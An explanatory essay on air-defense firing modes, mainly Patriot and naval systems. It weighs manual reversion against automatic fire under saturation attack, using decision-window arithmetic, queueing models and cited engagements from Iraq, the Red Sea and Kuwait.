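# Manual control of air defenses under saturation attack: what is lost when crews distrust the automation

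## Air-defense operating modes and the argument about manual control

Ground-based air defense protects cities, ports, airfields and troops by finding hostile aircraft, missiles and drones with radar and shooting them down, usually with guided missiles. Computers do most of this work, and in some systems they can do all of it, including deciding to fire. The people in charge choose how much of that decision to leave to the computer. In automatic mode, the system fires on any object that meets its criteria unless a person stops it. In semi-automatic mode, it tracks objects and recommends shots, but fires only when a person approves.

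Crews and commanders have had reason to distrust automatic mode, especially after American Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The obvious remedy is manual reversion, a return to a mode in which a person must approve each shot. The objection concerns saturation attacks, in which threats arrive faster than some part of the defense can handle them. A crew that has to approve every shot during such an attack may spare friendly aircraft but let through missiles and drones that automatic mode would have engaged. If so, reversion shifts danger from pilots to the people being defended, without necessarily reducing the total.

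Much of the public evidence comes from Patriot, which *Patriot*, a reference page from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes as the U.S. Army's primary air and missile defense system. Eighteen countries operate it. Its designers built it to shoot down aircraft, and later versions can also engage ballistic missiles, cruise missiles and loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target to dive on).

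### One engagement, step by step

A Patriot battery has a radar, a power plant, several launchers and a truck-mounted shelter called the engagement control station. According to the U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), that shelter is the only part of the battery with people in it during an air battle. An officer and an enlisted operator sit at two consoles, and a third soldier runs the communications. They control the radar and the launchers remotely.

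Suppose one object flies toward a port that the battery defends. The U.S. Army's general manual on air and missile defense (2020) divides the battery's response into a fixed sequence. The radar *surveils* an assigned volume of sky. When it *detects* something of possible military interest, the computer opens a *track*, the running record of that object's position, speed, classification and identity.

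Classification then determines what the object is, such as a cruise missile or a fighter, and identification determines whose side it is on. The 1987 version of Patriot had six identity labels, running from "true friend" and "assumed friend" through "unknown" to "hostile". The station can also interrogate the object by radio, and a friendly aircraft with working equipment sends back the right code.

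The next step is *threat evaluation*, which means working out where the object is heading, what it will hit and when. *Weapons assignment* then pairs the object with a launcher and a missile. To *engage* is to fire and, for Patriot, to guide the missile to its target. Finally, the crew or the system must *assess* whether the shot worked. If there is time, the battery fires once, checks the result and fires again if necessary. If there isn't time, it can fire two missiles almost together.

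An early mistake affects every later step. If the computer classifies a friendly jet as a missile, then correctly predicting the impact point, choosing the launcher and steering the interceptor all make it more likely that the jet will be shot down.

### What the mode switch changes

The U.S. Army's *FM 44-85* (1997), a later Patriot manual, explains that in both modes the computer evaluates every track, works out which ones are hostile and threatening, and ranks them for engagement. In one mode the system then carries out the engagements itself, and in the other it waits for the operator's command.

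"Manual" is a slightly misleading word for what crews revert to. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), an Army engineering psychologist's account of more than 35 years with the system, rates Patriot in semi-automatic mode as only a little more automated than Hawk, the missile system before it. Even in that mode, though, the computer finds, sorts and ranks the targets, and a person decides whether to fire.

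The crew also has plenty of control in automatic mode. The 1997 console had three buttons for controlling fire at an individual target. "Engage hold" prevented automatic launches against it. "Cease fire" stopped further shots but let missiles already in the air continue. "Hold fire" stopped further shots and destroyed any missiles in flight toward the target. A separate setting, the weapons control status, determines what the battery may shoot at. Under "weapons free", it may shoot at anything not positively identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", it may shoot only at tracks identified as hostile. Under "weapons hold", it may shoot only in self-defense or on a formal order. Automatic mode would therefore be far more dangerous to friendly pilots under weapons free than under weapons tight.

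With all these controls available, the mode matters most when nobody has decided whether to fire on a track. The operator may not have reached it yet, may be waiting for headquarters to answer, or may be unsure. If the track meets the criteria, the system fires on it in automatic mode but not in semi-automatic mode.

| A track nobody has decided on | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
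| Hostile missile, correctly classified | No shot; the missile gets through | Shot |
| Friendly aircraft, misclassified as a missile | No shot; the aircraft survives | Shot; a mistaken engagement |

Air defenders call a missile or drone that gets past the defense a *leaker*. A *mistaken engagement* is a shot at a friendly, civilian or nonexistent target, and one that hits the shooter's own side is *fratricide*.

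The difference between the modes grows with the load. In an invented example, twelve tracks need a decision within a minute, and the crew gets through eight. If the crew judges equally well in both modes, those eight have the same outcome in each. The system fires at none of the remaining four in semi-automatic mode, but at up to four in automatic. With only three tracks in the same minute, the crew decides on all of them, and the choice of mode hardly matters.

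The mode also changes which deadline the crew must meet. In semi-automatic mode, they must approve a shot within the decision window, the time between getting a usable track and the last moment a launch can still stop the threat. In automatic mode, a crew that doubts a shot must object before the computer fires or, failing that, before the interceptor reaches its target.

*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reproduces Thomas Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. At level six, it gives the operator a limited time to veto the suggestion before it acts. Patriot's two modes fit these neighboring levels fairly well, but Hawley regards the step between them as a discontinuity because the operator's job changes from making decisions to *supervisory control*, which means monitoring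 an automatic system and stepping in when needed. This role is also called being "on the loop". Hawley and colleagues describe an operator who switches to the automatic mode as trading control to the computer.

### Where the automatic mode came from

Hawley found Patriot's automatic mode so unlike the rest of the system that he once asked an engineer at the prime contractor where the mode's firing logic had come from. The engineer said the designers had adapted it from Safeguard, the first operational American defense against ballistic missiles, which the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s and then gave up under an arms treaty. Hawley is relying on his memory of the engineer's remark and offers no design document to support it, but it fits his account of how the two systems behaved.

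Once Safeguard was authorized to begin, its computer ran the battle almost by itself. Hawley thinks that was reasonable for a system designed to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, when commanders would tolerate nearly any risk. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in crowded and ambiguous airspace, where misclassifying or misidentifying a track is much more likely. Yet its automatic mode was mostly all-or-none, with few points at which operators could influence the computer's logic during an engagement.

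Some people in the Army wanted automatic to be Patriot's preferred mode. Hawley worked on development studies from the late 1970s until the Army fielded the system in January 1984, and the early results suggested that automatic should not be preferred, at least against ordinary aircraft. The firing logic was "brittle", meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. Hawley recalls that when Patriot entered service, the guidance told units not to use automatic mode. Under the U.S. Army's 1987 manual, operators selected the mode according to their unit's standing procedures.

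Ballistic missiles changed this. The Army began upgrading Patriot to engage short-range ones in 1988, and crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley has doubts about the mode but accepts that crews needed it, because a ballistic missile engagement is too complex and too short for a person to direct each step. He also mentions anecdotal reports of near-fratricides in that war. The Army came out of the war impressed with Patriot and, according to Hawley, began to rely on automatic mode more than was warranted.

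The early advice against automatic fire and the later practice were suited to different threats. The advice made sense when crews faced many aircraft, many of them friendly and most slow enough to give a person time to think. It is much weaker guidance for a crew facing a volley of ballistic missiles, and in a modern attack a crew may have to deal with aircraft and missiles at the same time.

### Misuse and disuse

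The standard vocabulary for trusting a machine too much or too little comes from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). *Misuse* is overreliance on automation, which leads people to monitor it badly or let it bias their decisions, and *disuse* is the neglect or underuse of automation. A third term, *abuse*, covers designers and managers who automate a job without regard for the effect on the people left in it. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) note in *A Framework of Automation Use*, an Army Research Laboratory report, that people often both misuse and disuse automation. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give a civilian example of disuse in which paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined the equipment's potential benefits.

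Here, "disuse" means leaving automation unused, whether or not the crew has good reason to distrust it. The term is not meant as a criticism. A crew may be right to switch off a faulty automatic mode, but its reasons don't change the effect on the defense against incoming missiles.

False alarms are a common cause of disuse, according to Parasuraman and Riley, often because designers set the alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the real event is. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a system mistakes one friendly track in a thousand for a missile. In a quiet week it follows 10,000 friendly tracks and five real missiles, and raises ten false alarms and at most five true ones. At least two alarms in three are false, so the crew learns to doubt them. Then a hundred missiles arrive in ten minutes, with almost no friendly aircraft in the sky. Nearly every alarm is now true, and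 the crew would be wrong to doubt them. Hawley and colleagues cite experiments in which trust was slow to recover after an automatic system had failed, so the crew may not lose the habit quickly.

Disuse of automation in air defense takes three forms, which differ in who withholds fire and how long it takes to allow it again.

- **A commander's choice of mode.** The commander orders semi-automatic operation, as the early Patriot guidance did. Everyone at the consoles knows the state of the system, and one switch reverses it.
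- **An informal workaround.** The crew leaves the switch at automatic but blocks it somewhere else, for instance by putting the launchers on standby so that the computer has nothing to fire. Hawley describes this practice from 2003, though in that case it followed a decision from above, apparently because commanders wanted a second look before any launch. The console then shows one mode while the battery behaves as if in another, and safety depends on everybody remembering why.
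- **Withdrawal of authority.** A higher headquarters takes away the battery's permission to fire. After the second shootdown of 2003 the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from engaging anything without specific authorization, even in self-defense. The crew may trust their equipment completely; they still have to call someone and wait.

Hawley judged that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time for that call, and that the Air Force's order effectively took Patriot out of the fight. The U.S. Army's 2020 manual instead requires commanders to delegate authorization to the lowest level possible.

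### The argument against manual reversion

Near the end of his paper, Hawley argues briefly that some situations, such as a saturation attack by ballistic missiles, clearly need a high level of automation. Operators could be overwhelmed, he writes, if they insist on making each decision or supervise "too closely on-the-loop". He means that they trust the automation too little to give it the latitude the engagement requires.

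He is an unlikely advocate for automatic fire. In the same paper he blames the 2003 shootdowns largely on over-trust, saying the Army relied on the system naively and prepared its crews poorly to oversee it. He also doubts that people can supervise such a system well at all, because they are bad at staying alert through long uneventful periods. He sees under-trust as the opposite form of the same problem. He gives no figures for his warning and says only that crews "could" be overwhelmed. The full argument needs four premises.

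1. Large or fast attacks exceed what people can decide in the time available.
2. Manual reversion makes the person the bottleneck of the defense.
3. The added leakers do more harm than the avoided mistaken engagements would have done.
4. Crews under such a load do not judge targets well enough to change that balance.

Therefore manual reversion moves risk and does not remove it.

Whether Premise 1 is true depends on the attack and the crew. It can be true because there are many targets, or because a single missile is so fast that it may leave no time for a considered decision. Slow drones in small groups may leave plenty of time. In a 1997 manual, the U.S. Army accepted a version of the premise for the headquarters above the battery. According to the manual, the volume of operations rules out an efficient response from the top, and controllers should manage "by exception", preventing prohibited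 engagements instead of directing every one, much as a crew does in automatic mode.

The second premise can fail even where the first holds, because the battery may run out of something else, such as missiles, before the crew runs out of attention. A Patriot battery in its 1987 form had up to eight launchers with four missiles each, 32 in all. If it fires two missiles at each target, it can engage 16 targets before reloading, which leaves at least 44 of 60 incoming missiles unengaged however fast the crew approves. Approval is the bottleneck only when the battery has missiles to fire, a radar free to guide them and targets within reach, and lacks only a person's approval.

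Premise 3 compares different kinds of losses, and whether it holds depends on the circumstances. Reverting to manual control could easily be the better choice when dozens of friendly aircraft are overhead and a handful of inaccurate missiles are falling on open ground, but it would be hard to defend when there are no friendly aircraft in the area and the missiles threaten a city. The premise also depends on how often the automation errs, so evidence that a particular software version misclassifies aircraft counts directly against it.

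The fourth premise is a reply to the best reason for keeping a person in the decision, which is that people catch the computer's mistakes. Reversion would be well worth some delay if the crew refused only the bad shots and promptly approved the good ones, but a hurried crew that approves whatever the computer recommends adds the delay and catches nothing. Hawley's remark that an automated system in the hands of a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated suggests that such a crew would approve everything, but he was describing crews who trusted the machine. A crew that has reverted out of distrust might instead refuse good shots.

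If the first two premises hold, crews will fail to engage some threats that automatic mode would have engaged, so reverting to manual control creates a new risk while reducing an old one. Whether that exchange is a bad one depends on the third and fourth premises, so a critic of manual control who has shown only that crews are slow has not shown that they should leave the system in automatic mode.

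## How much time a crew has to decide

A person can approve every shot only if there is enough time between the first usable track and the last useful launch. A few distances and speeds are enough for a rough estimate of this decision window.

Suppose a missile flies straight at the radar at speed *v*, and the radar first picks it up at distance *D*. The defenders have to stop it before it gets too close, because an interceptor needs some room to steer and because debris from a very close intercept can still do damage. Call that minimum distance *M*. The missile takes (*D* − *M*) / *v* to get there. The interceptor has to arrive at the same moment, so at speed *u* it must leave *M* / *u* earlier. The radar and computer also need a time *t* to turn the first echoes into a track. What remains is the window:

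**window = (D − M) / v − M / u − t**

For a low-flying missile, *D* depends mostly on the Earth's curvature. Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so the curvature hides cruise missiles from ground radars until they are close (CSIS, 2021). *Radar Horizon / Line of Sight*, a page from the Naval Air Warfare Center Weapons Division's *Electronic Warfare and Radar Systems Engineering Handbook* (1997), gives the standard approximation. The horizon distance in nautical miles is 1.23 times the sum of the square roots of the antenna's height and the target's height, both in feet. For a ship's antenna 20 m up and a missile 5 m above the waves, that distance is 14.9 nautical miles, or 27.6 km.

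If that missile flies at 0.3 km/s, a little under the speed of sound, it takes about 75 seconds to get from the horizon to a minimum range of 5 km. An interceptor flying at 0.9 km/s needs five to six seconds to reach the same point. If forming a track takes another five seconds, the crew has about 65 seconds to decide.

### Four illustrative cases

The table applies the formula to single threats, assuming each track takes five seconds to form. The inputs are illustrative round numbers, not the specifications of real weapons. The last column shows how long the crew can take over its first decision and still have time to fire, spend five seconds checking the result and fire again.

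| Threat | First seen at | Minimum intercept range | Interceptor speed | Window for one shot | Window that leaves time for a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea-skimming missile, 0.3 km/s | 27.6 km | 5 km | 0.9 km/s | 65 s | 51 s |
| Sea-skimming missile, 0.9 km/s | 27.6 km | 5 km | 0.9 km/s | 14.5 s | None |
| Slow drone, 0.05 km/s | 20 km | 2 km | 0.9 km/s | 350 s | 345 s |
| Hypersonic weapon, 1.5 km/s | 150 km | 15 km | 1.5 km/s | 75 s | 45 s |

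Most of these figures probably overstate the time available. The formula assumes that a launcher is ready, that the interceptor flies at full speed from the moment of launch, and that the radar detects a sea-skimmer as soon as it clears the horizon. Near a coast, the radar may detect it later. In *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats*, a 1993 article from the Johns Hopkins laboratory that helped the U.S. Navy plan its ship defenses, Ousborne warns that radar clutter close to land shortens detection ranges against small, low missiles.

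Manual approval can let missiles through even when the crew meets the deadline, because the delay can leave no time for a second shot (see the second-shot column). Against the slower sea-skimmer, each second of delay brings the intercept about 225 m closer to the ship. If a crew fires as soon as it has a track, its first shot reaches the missile nearly 20 km out, which leaves plenty of time for another. A crew that takes 60 seconds gets only one shot. If each shot had an independent 70 percent chance of success, the missile would get through 9 percent of the time with two shots and 30 percent with one.

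Against the faster sea-skimmer, the crew has too little time in either mode to see whether the first interceptor missed and then fire a second. Even an interceptor launched at the first usable track meets the missile about 18 seconds after it crosses the horizon, and the last useful launch comes less than two seconds after that. The defenders would have to fire two interceptors nearly together from the start.

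Engineers usually work with *reaction time*, which Ousborne defines as the time from detection to missile launch, so it includes both forming the track and deciding. Boord and Hoffman use ten seconds in a textbook example, and the National Academies' *Review and Evaluation of the Air Force Hypersonic Technology Program* (1998) uses eight for a hypothetical surface-to-air missile system. The faster sea-skimmer allows at most 19.5 seconds from detection to launch, so a ship that reacted in eight or ten would have about ten seconds to spare. But both figures are modeling assumptions, not measurements of how long a crew takes to decide whether a track is hostile. For such conditions, Ousborne advised operators to control the system through rules set in advance rather than react to each threat in real time.

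### Why late detection can matter more than speed

The hypersonic weapon in the table is five times as fast as the slower sea-skimmer, but it leaves the crew ten more seconds to decide because the radar detects it more than five times as far away. A weapon first seen at 150 km would have to fly at about 4.6 km/s, three times the speed assumed here, to leave only the 14.5 seconds that the faster sea-skimmer allows.

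High-flying weapons can come into view much farther away than that. According to DIACC's *Hypersonic Aircraft*, a paper from an air force conference in Dubai, a Russian Zircon missile cruising at an altitude of 20 km could appear above a radar's horizon 582 km away and would pass overhead 3 minutes 32 seconds later. The sea-skimmer flying at 0.9 km/s, about a third as fast, would reach the ship 31 seconds after appearing.

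Speed still matters a great deal. The drone appears closer than either sea-skimmer but leaves nearly six minutes, because it covers only 50 m each second. The time available depends on the ratio of distance to speed, and against a low-flying missile the defenders can usually gain more time by detecting it farther away. Doubling the interceptor's speed would add less than three seconds to the 14.5-second window, whereas raising the antenna from 20 m to 80 m would push the horizon out to 46 km and lengthen the window to 35 seconds. No ship has room for a mast that tall, which is one reason navies put radars on aircraft. An airborne radar helps only if it can send the ship a good enough track in time and the interceptor can home on a target that the ship cannot see.

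A faster interceptor meets the attacking missile farther from the ship, which leaves more time for another attempt. Boord and Hoffman, in *Missile Defense Problem*, calculate where the first intercept happens when a ship launches ten seconds after detecting a missile at 56 km. If the missile and the interceptor both fly at Mach 1 (the speed of sound), they meet 26 km from the ship. An interceptor flying at Mach 3 meets the same missile at 39 km. If the missile flies at Mach 3 and the interceptor at Mach 1, they meet at 11 km.

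A small radar echo can also cause late detection. Boord and Hoffman note that doubling a radar's range against a given target takes 16 times the power. A target with a sixteenth of the echo would therefore show up at half the distance. With that smaller echo, the drone in the table would show up at 10 km instead of 20, and the window would fall from about 350 seconds to about 153.

Each combination of threat and weapon has a detection distance at which the crew has no time to decide. With the inputs above, it is about 8 km for the slower sea-skimmer, 14.5 km for the faster one, 37.5 km for the hypersonic weapon and 2.4 km for the drone. If the radar first detects the threat any closer than that, even an automatic launch at the first usable track is too late.

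### Hypersonic weapons that maneuver

The 75-second figure for the hypersonic weapon applies only if it flies straight toward a known target. Real hypersonic weapons can turn, so the crew may not be able to use much of that time.

Wright and Tracy (2023), in *Hypersonic Weapons*, study gliders that rockets boost to more than five times the speed of sound. They glide at altitudes of 30 to 40 km, where ground radars could detect them from about 400 km away or farther. At 1.5 km/s, detection at 400 km would give the crew about four minutes. But a battery like Patriot can defend an area only a few tens of kilometers in radius, and a glider can change its aim point by hundreds of kilometers as it descends. For much of those four minutes, the battery would have a good track on a glider that might be heading for another city. DIACC likewise suggests that defenders could have less time to decide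 because they cannot predict the impact point early.

If the weapon's destination becomes clear only when the weapon is 75 km away, a crew that already has a track on it has 30 seconds to approve a launch. At 50 km, the crew has 13 seconds. Automatic mode can save only the time a person would take after the weapon finishes its turn, because the computer cannot determine the destination before then either.

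An interceptor launched in time is also more likely to miss a target that maneuvers. Wright and Tracy start from a rule in guidance theory that an interceptor needs two to three times the sideways acceleration of its target to hit it reliably. Sideways acceleration in the atmosphere grows with the square of speed. Using estimates of mass and lift for the newest Patriot interceptor and a typical glider, they find that the interceptor must be roughly as fast as the glider when the two meet. They estimate the interceptor's speed at about 1.8 km/s, or Mach 6. A glider that begins its final dive faster than about Mach 10 would stay above Mach 6 for much of the way down, so Patriot could not be expected to stop it reliably in either mode.

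Ukraine has had similar trouble with Russian Iskander ballistic missiles, which can maneuver as they approach. Major General Borys Kremenetskyi, its defense attaché in Washington, told the defense publisher Janes that Patriot was intercepting fewer Russian missiles because Russia had changed their trajectories. *Iskander*, a 2025 commentary from the British defense institute RUSI, lists two possible explanations: improved decoys, and a steeper flight path, which it considers plausible because it would shorten reaction times and let the missile turn harder. It reports that Russia had fired 939 Iskander and Kinzhal missiles at Ukraine by late October 2025 and that the defenders had intercepted 227. Some of the others were aimed at places with no Patriot battery nearby, so the figures don't show how often Patriot fails or how often crews are too slow.

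### Times from real engagements

Ballistic missiles fly for longer than these windows suggest. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a presentation for an MIT course, gives flight times of three to four minutes for Iraq's short-range Al Samoud and six to seven for the longer-range Al Hussein. Those times are measured from launch. If a battery's radar detects a missile 150 km away approaching at 1.5 km/s, the crew has the same 75 seconds as in the hypersonic case, however long the missile has already been flying.

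Bertuccelli also breaks a Patriot engagement into steps. Detection takes about 20 seconds, with help from other radars and aircraft. The crew then takes 10 to 60 seconds to verify the launch, look at the predicted impact point and identify the target. Selecting a launcher and loading data into the interceptor take another 20 seconds. The whole sequence lasts 50 to 100 seconds, and all of the variation comes from the crew's step, which is also the one the mode switch affects most. A three-minute flight leaves time for even the slowest sequence if the warning comes early enough, but a missile that appears over the horizon at 0.9 km/s would arrive in 31 seconds, before the fastest sequence could finish.

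Captains of American destroyers in the Red Sea have described much shorter times. The Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, began firing ballistic missiles at ships there in late 2023. Nieberg (2024), in *USS Carney had ‘seconds’ to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*, quotes the *Carney*'s captain, Commander Jeremy Robertson: "from start to finish, it's anywhere from nine to 20 seconds." In that time his crew had to work out whether the missile was coming toward them and whether they could reach it. They also had to make sure nobody was on deck near the launchers.

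Robertson may have meant the time his crew took rather than the time it had. Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*, from a February 2024 *60 Minutes* report, helps separate the two. In it, Vice Admiral Brad Cooper puts the missiles' speed at about 3,000 miles an hour, or 1.3 km/s, and says a destroyer captain has 9 to 15 seconds to decide. Commander Justin Smith of USS Mason says he can see the missiles one to two minutes out. With the minimum range and interceptor speed assumed for the hypersonic weapon, that warning would give a window of roughly 35 to 95 seconds, of which the captain's 9 to 15 seconds is a fraction. Presumably the crew spends the rest working out where the missile is heading and preparing a recommendation, or keeps it as a margin against error. The formula therefore gives an upper limit on decision time, and the person deciding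 may get much less.

The Navy's record in the Red Sea is also evidence against a simple version of the first premise, that fast attacks leave people no time to decide. By the time of the broadcast, four American warships had shot down more than a dozen of these ballistic missiles, and their captains said they made the decision themselves. A practiced crew that expects an attack can apparently do a lot in 15 seconds. But most of these engagements involved only one or two targets at a time, and Jan van Tol, a retired Navy captain, told Military Times that it remained to be seen how crews would handle larger salvos.

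The destroyer USS Gravely shot down a Houthi cruise missile at about 11:30 p.m. on January 30, without injuries or damage, according to CENTCOM (2024), the U.S. military command for the Middle East. CENTCOM didn't give the distance, but a senior defense official later confirmed to Military Times (*A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely*, 2024) that the ship had used its Phalanx, a radar-guided gun for last-ditch defense, at a range of less than a nautical mile.

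Lendon's CNN report, *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*, cites an estimate by Carl Schuster, a former Navy captain, that the missile was flying at about 600 miles an hour and was about four seconds from impact. A missile at that speed covers a mile in six seconds, so the margin was roughly that long. The automated gun probably fired for two or three seconds. American ships normally destroyed such missiles at eight miles or more, so this one flew for about 40 seconds after it would usually have been stopped.

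The missile's speed was close to that of the slower sea-skimmer in the table, which leaves 65 seconds for a decision if the ship sees it at the horizon. The official declined to explain why Gravely had used its gun, and van Tol suggested several possibilities other than hesitation by the crew. The missile may have flown so low that the radar picked it up late, or the ship may have fired at it earlier with longer-range weapons and missed. Without knowing the reason, nobody can count the incident as a failure of human approval. It does show the value of a short-range weapon that can still fire when it is too late to use the longer-range ones.

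### The drone at Port Shuaiba

A crew has no time to decide when nobody detects the threat. On March 1, 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, an Iranian drone hit an American command post at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait and killed six soldiers. According to ABC News's *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses* (2026), Army investigators identified the drone as a jet-powered Shahed.

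Soldiers at a port in Kuwait had been sheltering in bunkers since 7 a.m. At about 9:38 an all-clear came over the port's loudspeaker, and they took off their helmets and protective gear. About 20 minutes later, a drone came through the roof. The Army's investigation found that neither radar nor any other defensive measure had detected it and that no alarm had sounded, according to the Associated Press' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026).

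Accounts of the port's defenses conflict. The Army's report says that all American installations in Kuwait had layered defenses against ballistic missiles and drones, but officers told the Associated Press that commanders had known the port lacked defenses against drones. Two officials quoted in IBTimes UK's *US Officials Question 'Makeshift' Facility in Kuwait After Troop Deaths* said the port had no American gun system for shooting down rockets and drones. Kuwaiti interceptors were reportedly in the area, but it is unclear whether anyone used them.

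The dispute matters for deciding who was at fault, but not for choosing a firing mode. A slow drone that a radar picks up at 20 km can leave a crew nearly six minutes to decide. If the drone isn't detected, there is no track, and neither a crew nor an automatic system can engage it. Any count of the leakers caused by manual control therefore has to leave out attacks like this one.

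## How many threats a crew can handle

A single subsonic sea-skimmer can leave a crew 65 seconds to decide whether to fire, and they have less time if they are already dealing with another missile. A big enough attack overloads the defense by exceeding at least one of three limits.

- **Human decisions.** More tracks need a yes or a no than the crew can get through before the deadlines pass.
- **Fire-control channels.** The system can guide interceptors against only so many targets at once.
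- **Interceptors in stock.** The launchers run empty.

Manual reversion worsens only the limit on human decisions, so if channels or missiles run out first, faster approval gains little.

### A salvo of twelve missiles

Suppose twelve subsonic sea-skimmers come over the horizon together, each leaving a window of 65 seconds. The ship has two operators who can both approve shots, and each decision takes one of them 20 seconds. After a minute each has finished three, so the ship fires at six missiles. Nobody has decided on the other six, and in semi-automatic mode the ship never fires at them. The general rule is:

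**decisions completed = operators × (window ÷ time per decision, rounded down)**

The same two operators complete 34 decisions against slow drones, which leave 350 seconds, but none against supersonic sea-skimmers, which leave about 14 seconds.

The result depends heavily on the assumed 20 seconds per decision. Bertuccelli's breakdown of a Patriot engagement gave 10 to 60 seconds for the crew's step. At 10 seconds per decision, the two operators would barely have time for all twelve missiles, and at 60 they would get through two. American destroyer captains in the Red Sea had 9 to 15 seconds for each decision. At that pace, one person would approve between four and seven shots in 65 seconds.

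The rule also assumes that operators must judge each missile separately. Twelve missiles flying in formation from a hostile coast may require only a single judgment, after which the operators just have to press the buttons. If a few friendly fighters were on the same bearing, the crew would have to judge each track separately. A crew's capacity therefore depends on how ambiguous the tracks are as well as how many there are.

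A crew that approves fire on one of these missiles within 51 seconds has time to shoot, check the result and shoot again. Four of the six approvals come early enough for that, and the last two allow one shot each. If every shot has an independent 70 percent chance of success, about seven of the twelve missiles get through: the six that nobody decided on and, on average, one that the interceptors missed. In automatic mode, with up to two shots at every missile, about one gets through.

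### When channels or interceptors run out first

That comparison gives the ship as many channels and interceptors as it can use. Few ships would have that many, so the next table limits the equipment. It assumes that the ship fires once at each missile and that each engagement ties up a channel from launch until five seconds after the intercept. The interceptors fly at 0.9 km/s, three times as fast as the missiles.

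| What the ship has | Missiles engaged in automatic mode | Missiles engaged with manual approval | Cost of manual approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Two channels | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Three or more channels | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Three or more channels, but only six interceptors | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The crew is equally slow in every row, but the ship shoots down anywhere from zero to six fewer missiles under manual control than under automatic control. With one or two channels, the entire loss comes from the first 20 seconds, when the channels sit idle while the operators make their first decisions. With three, the operators can't make decisions fast enough to keep the channels busy. With six interceptors, the ship runs out before the attack ends in either mode.

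The last row doesn't show which six of the twelve missiles the ship engages. If some were decoys, a crew might use the interceptors better than the computer would, but only if the crew could identify the decoys.

Models of air defense often leave out the crew and treat the number of fire channels as the limit on how many threats a ship can handle. *Multi-ship cooperative air defense model based on queuing theory* (Ma, Wu and Liu, 2022) represents each ship as a service desk with several "fire units", one for each missile it can intercept at the same time. In the paper's worked example, a ship has seven fire units and an interception takes an average of 60 seconds, so the ship can handle one missile every 8.6 seconds on average.

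Two operators who each need 20 seconds per decision can together make one every 10 seconds. On a ship like that one, people and equipment would reach their limits at nearly the same rate of attack. If each decision took 15 seconds instead, the fire units would be the slower part, and manual approval would only slightly reduce the number of threats the ship could engage in a long attack. These figures are inputs to a model, not measurements of a real ship, but they show that a few seconds per decision can determine whether the crew or the equipment is the bottleneck.

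### Attacks that arrive as a stream

Many attacks last for hours, with threats arriving one after another. The operators then have a queue, and the important measure is the share of tracks whose deadline passes before anyone gets to them.

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, mostly deals with customers who stay until they are served, but Barrer (1957), of the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group in Washington, studied customers who leave. The introduction to his paper, *Queuing with Impatient Customers and Indifferent Clerks*, is reprinted in Improbable Research's *How waiting in line is like war* (2012). It gives the examples of telephone callers, men who want a haircut in their lunch hour, and attacking airplanes, which are within range of the guns for only a limited time. In Barrer's model, each customer is available for a fixed time and the clerks pick at random from those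 waiting. He was interested in the rate at which customers escape.

In a companion paper, *Queuing with Impatient Customers and Ordered Service* (1957), Barrer considered two kinds of deadline. A customer whose service has begun before the deadline stays until it is finished under the first kind, but leaves at the deadline under the second. Approving a shot is closer to the second, because an approval that comes after the last useful launch time is worthless and has still used up the operator's time.

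In the simplest case, tracks cannot wait, so any that arrives while both operators are busy is lost. This roughly describes a crew whose window is barely longer than one decision takes. *Queueing Theory with Reneging* (Bocquet, 2005), a review for Australia's defense research organization, gives the standard solution, which the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang derived in 1917 to find how many calls a busy telephone exchange would lose.

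Let *r* be the average number of new tracks that arrive in the time one decision takes. If the tracks arrive at random, the chances of finding no operator busy, one busy or both busy are in the proportion 1 : *r* : *r*²/2. A new track is lost only when both are busy, so:

**share lost = (r²/2) / (1 + r + r²/2)**

If one track arrives every ten seconds and each decision takes 20 seconds, *r* is 2. The proportion is 1 : 2 : 2, so the crew loses 2 tracks in 5, or 40 percent. If one track arrives every five seconds, *r* is 4 and the proportion is 1 : 4 : 8, so the crew loses 8 in 13, or about 62 percent.

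The two operators lose 40 percent of the tracks because random arrivals bunch together, as Bocquet points out, and the operators cannot use the quiet moments to get ahead. At 20 seconds per decision each, they can finish one every ten seconds, which on average is exactly enough, so they would lose none if the tracks came at even intervals.

If tracks can wait, the operators can clear a bunch in the lull that follows it. Bocquet also gives a formula for customers who wait up to a fixed limit. A subsonic sea-skimmer with a 65-second window can wait about 45 seconds before someone has to start on it, and a slow drone about 330. For two operators at 20 seconds per decision, the formula gives these losses:

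| Average gap between new tracks | No waiting | Tracks can wait 45 s | Tracks can wait 330 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 s | 20% | 2% | Almost none |
| 10 s | 40% | 14% | 3% |
| 5 s | 62% | 50% | 50% |

Letting tracks wait reduces losses a great deal in the first two rows and much less in the last. When a new track arrives every five seconds and the two operators together can finish one every ten, they lose at least half of the tracks, however long each track can wait. For two operators, the minimum fraction lost is 1 − 2/*r*, and only more operators or quicker decisions can lower it.

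These percentages are slightly optimistic because they count a track as handled in time once an operator starts on it before the deadline, even though a long decision could still finish too late. A larger problem is that the formulas assume a steady, random stream. A real raid ends, which helps the defenders because they may be able to clear a backlog after the last drone has appeared. But an attacker who can time launches can make everything arrive together instead of leaving the bunching to chance.

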